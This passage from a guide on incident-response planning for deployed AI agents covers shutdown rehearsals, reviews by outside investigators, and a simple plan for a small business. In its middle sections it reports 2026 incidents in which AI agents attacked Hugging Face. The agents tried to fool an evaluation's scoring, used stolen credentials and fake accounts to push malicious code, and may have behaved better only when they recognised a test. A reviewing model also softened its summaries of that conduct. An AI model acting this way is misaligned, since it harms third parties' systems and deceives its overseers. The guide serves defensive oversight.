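| Discussion exercise | Every 6 months | Within 5 minutes of hearing about the alert, the group names one person for each decision. It finds B's number using only the plan | Timed notes by a facilitator from outside the team |
| Live shutdown | Every 3 months, and after any change to the gateway | All 40 runs end within 3 minutes. No machine makes an outside connection after that | The model provider's usage record and the gateway's log |
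| Revocation | Every month | The old credential fails within the time on the list, and its replacement works | The log of the service that accepts the credential |
| Out-of-hours page | Every month | A person ends the test run within 15 minutes | The pager's record and the run's log |
| Contact calls | Ten customers every 3 months, half of them at night | Within 30 minutes, each call reaches somebody who can disable a credential | Phone records, and the customers themselves |

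Ten calls are usually enough to show that a contact list is badly out of date. If 8 of the 40 entries are outdated, ten chosen at random have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one. Ten calls almost certainly won't find all eight, so staff should check the whole list if any call fails. In the worked incident, Larkfield had last called B in August, and B's first number no longer reached anyone at night.

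A failed test is useful if somebody fixes the fault and repeats the test. If Larkfield has passed every rehearsal for two years, the rehearsals are probably too easy.

### A plan that exists only on paper

A customer or an auditor can learn a lot from a few requests:

- Ask the owner to end a test run while you watch. If she has to ask a colleague for access, or a director for permission, she has the title without the authority.
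- Ask when staff last stopped every agent at once. An untested shutdown has no date, or a date before the last big change to the system.
- Read the contact list. Addresses that begin "sales" or "info" lead to people who can't disable a key. Then call two of the numbers after midnight.
- Ask to see a rehearsal that went wrong, and what changed afterwards.
- Look for people who have left. If the deputy resigned in the spring, nobody has used the plan since then.

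None of this requires any knowledge of AI, so Larkfield's customers could ask for it before they let the agent into their repositories.

### Who should review the incident

Larkfield should hold its own review within five working days, while people still remember what they thought at the time. Staff compare the actual times with those in the plan and find a reason for each difference. They may judge the shared address list leniently because they wrote it, which an outside reviewer has less reason to do.

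The 2026 incidents led to two outside reviews on quite different terms. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's incident. METR has also signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents at Anthropic.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks at first, with extensions by mutual agreement |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July formally, but almost entirely from 7 July in practice | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
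| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board | "Wide-ranging access", including transcripts |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Report | Published on 26 August | None found by late November |

The review at OpenAI produced findings that OpenAI might not have reached by itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked so that they could fool it. The reviewers were supposed to visit only once, and had about 285 transcripts on that visit. They pointed out gaps in this material, and OpenAI twice invited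 them back and gave them more.

But the terms left out almost everything that an incident plan covers. The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. So no outsider has published a review of the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue, or of the restart on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate OpenAI's understanding, but the account is OpenAI's own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt OpenAI gave the agents.

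According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR had already called for thorough investigations in which outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data to trace the behaviour to its cause. The reviewers at OpenAI couldn't query the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, and OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from accessing that model. The reviewers also couldn't analyse the training data, because the causes in training were out of scope.

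They also had more material than three people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues report that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a misleading description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first had been too harsh. A model from another developer would have been safer for at least some of the checking.

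OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. In a comment on the copy posted to LessWrong, a discussion forum (*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*), one reader argues that such a review should not be called independent, because OpenAI had editorial control and the reviewers' access to future incidents depends on its goodwill. The reviewers partly concede the second point. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

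The report contains plenty that is embarrassing to OpenAI, so dismissing it for these reasons would go too far. Its narrow scope is a more serious problem than the redactions, because readers can see a redaction if the reviewers mark it but can't see which questions nobody was allowed to ask.

Anthropic's terms look better, especially on time and staff, but they are only promises until METR publishes. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, showed no report on the Anthropic incidents as of 23 November. This is weak evidence that none has been published, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report. METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerns the speed of the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the incident investigation. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly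 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates in the 5 November report, so redactions could limit the incident report too.

On 23 October, AISI published an investigation of the models' behaviour in the incident alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic built the model and AISI ran the test, so each can check the other's part in the incident, but neither is independent about its own. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. This matters to an operator considering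 a newer model after an incident, because a model that merely recognised the test may behave no better in deployment.

Larkfield can't invite METR in, but it can agree terms with a security consultant before anything goes wrong:

- The consultant chooses the questions, including questions about what managers decided.
- She can read any log and speak to any employee alone.
- Larkfield can remove only credentials, personal data and customers' secrets from the report. She marks each removal and gives the reason.
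- She sends the report to the affected customers at the same time as to Larkfield.
- Larkfield pays her in advance, whatever she finds.

Payment doesn't have to compromise independence if the other terms are met. METR took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for the analysis. Its need for future access was a larger source of pressure.

### A version for a small operator

A garden centre with six staff uses a vendor's agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. The centre has no gateway, engineers or on-call staff, and its incident response plan can fit on one page.

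| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Answer emails about orders. Refund up to $50. Don't change prices, delete messages or write to anyone who hasn't written first |
| Block | The payment company refuses any refund above $50 |
| Automatic termination | The agent switches off after 20 refunds in a day |
| Pause | Anyone on the staff who sees a reply they can't explain switches the agent off and phones the owner |
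| Owner and deputy | The manager and the assistant manager. Each has the login and has used the off switch |
| Hours | 08:00 to 18:00. Outside these hours the agent only drafts replies |
| Credentials | The connections to the mailbox, the order list and the payment company, with instructions for cutting each one from the garden centre's side |
| Contacts | The vendor's incident line, the payment company, the bank, a local IT firm and the data protection authority |
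| Restart | The vendor explains the cause in writing, the manager repeats the off-switch test, and the agent drafts replies for a week |

Most of this depends on the vendor. Before buying, the garden centre should obtain:

1. An off switch that its own staff can use at any hour, without opening a support ticket.
2. Limits on refunds and other permissions that the vendor or the payment company enforces in software. An instruction in the prompt isn't enough.
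3. A list of every connection and credential the vendor holds for it.
4. Records of what the agent read, sent and changed, in a form that staff can download.
5. A spending limit, or at least an alert. METR added spending alerts to its keys where it could after the theft.
6. A promise to report any incident involving its agent within 24 hours, and a phone number that somebody answers at night.
7. Notice before the vendor changes the model, so that staff can repeat their tests.
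8. The date and result of the vendor's last shutdown test.

The manager can check the first four in half an hour. She sends the agent a test order, asks for a $60 refund and sees whether the payment company refuses it. She then presses the off switch, sends another email and waits to see whether the agent replies. Finally she cuts the mailbox connection from her own side and downloads the record of what the agent did.

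A vendor may refuse some of these requests, particularly from a customer this small. The garden centre can manage without notice of model changes if it repeats the test every month. If the vendor can't supply the off switch or the enforced limits, the agent should only draft replies, and staff should send them and issue any refunds.
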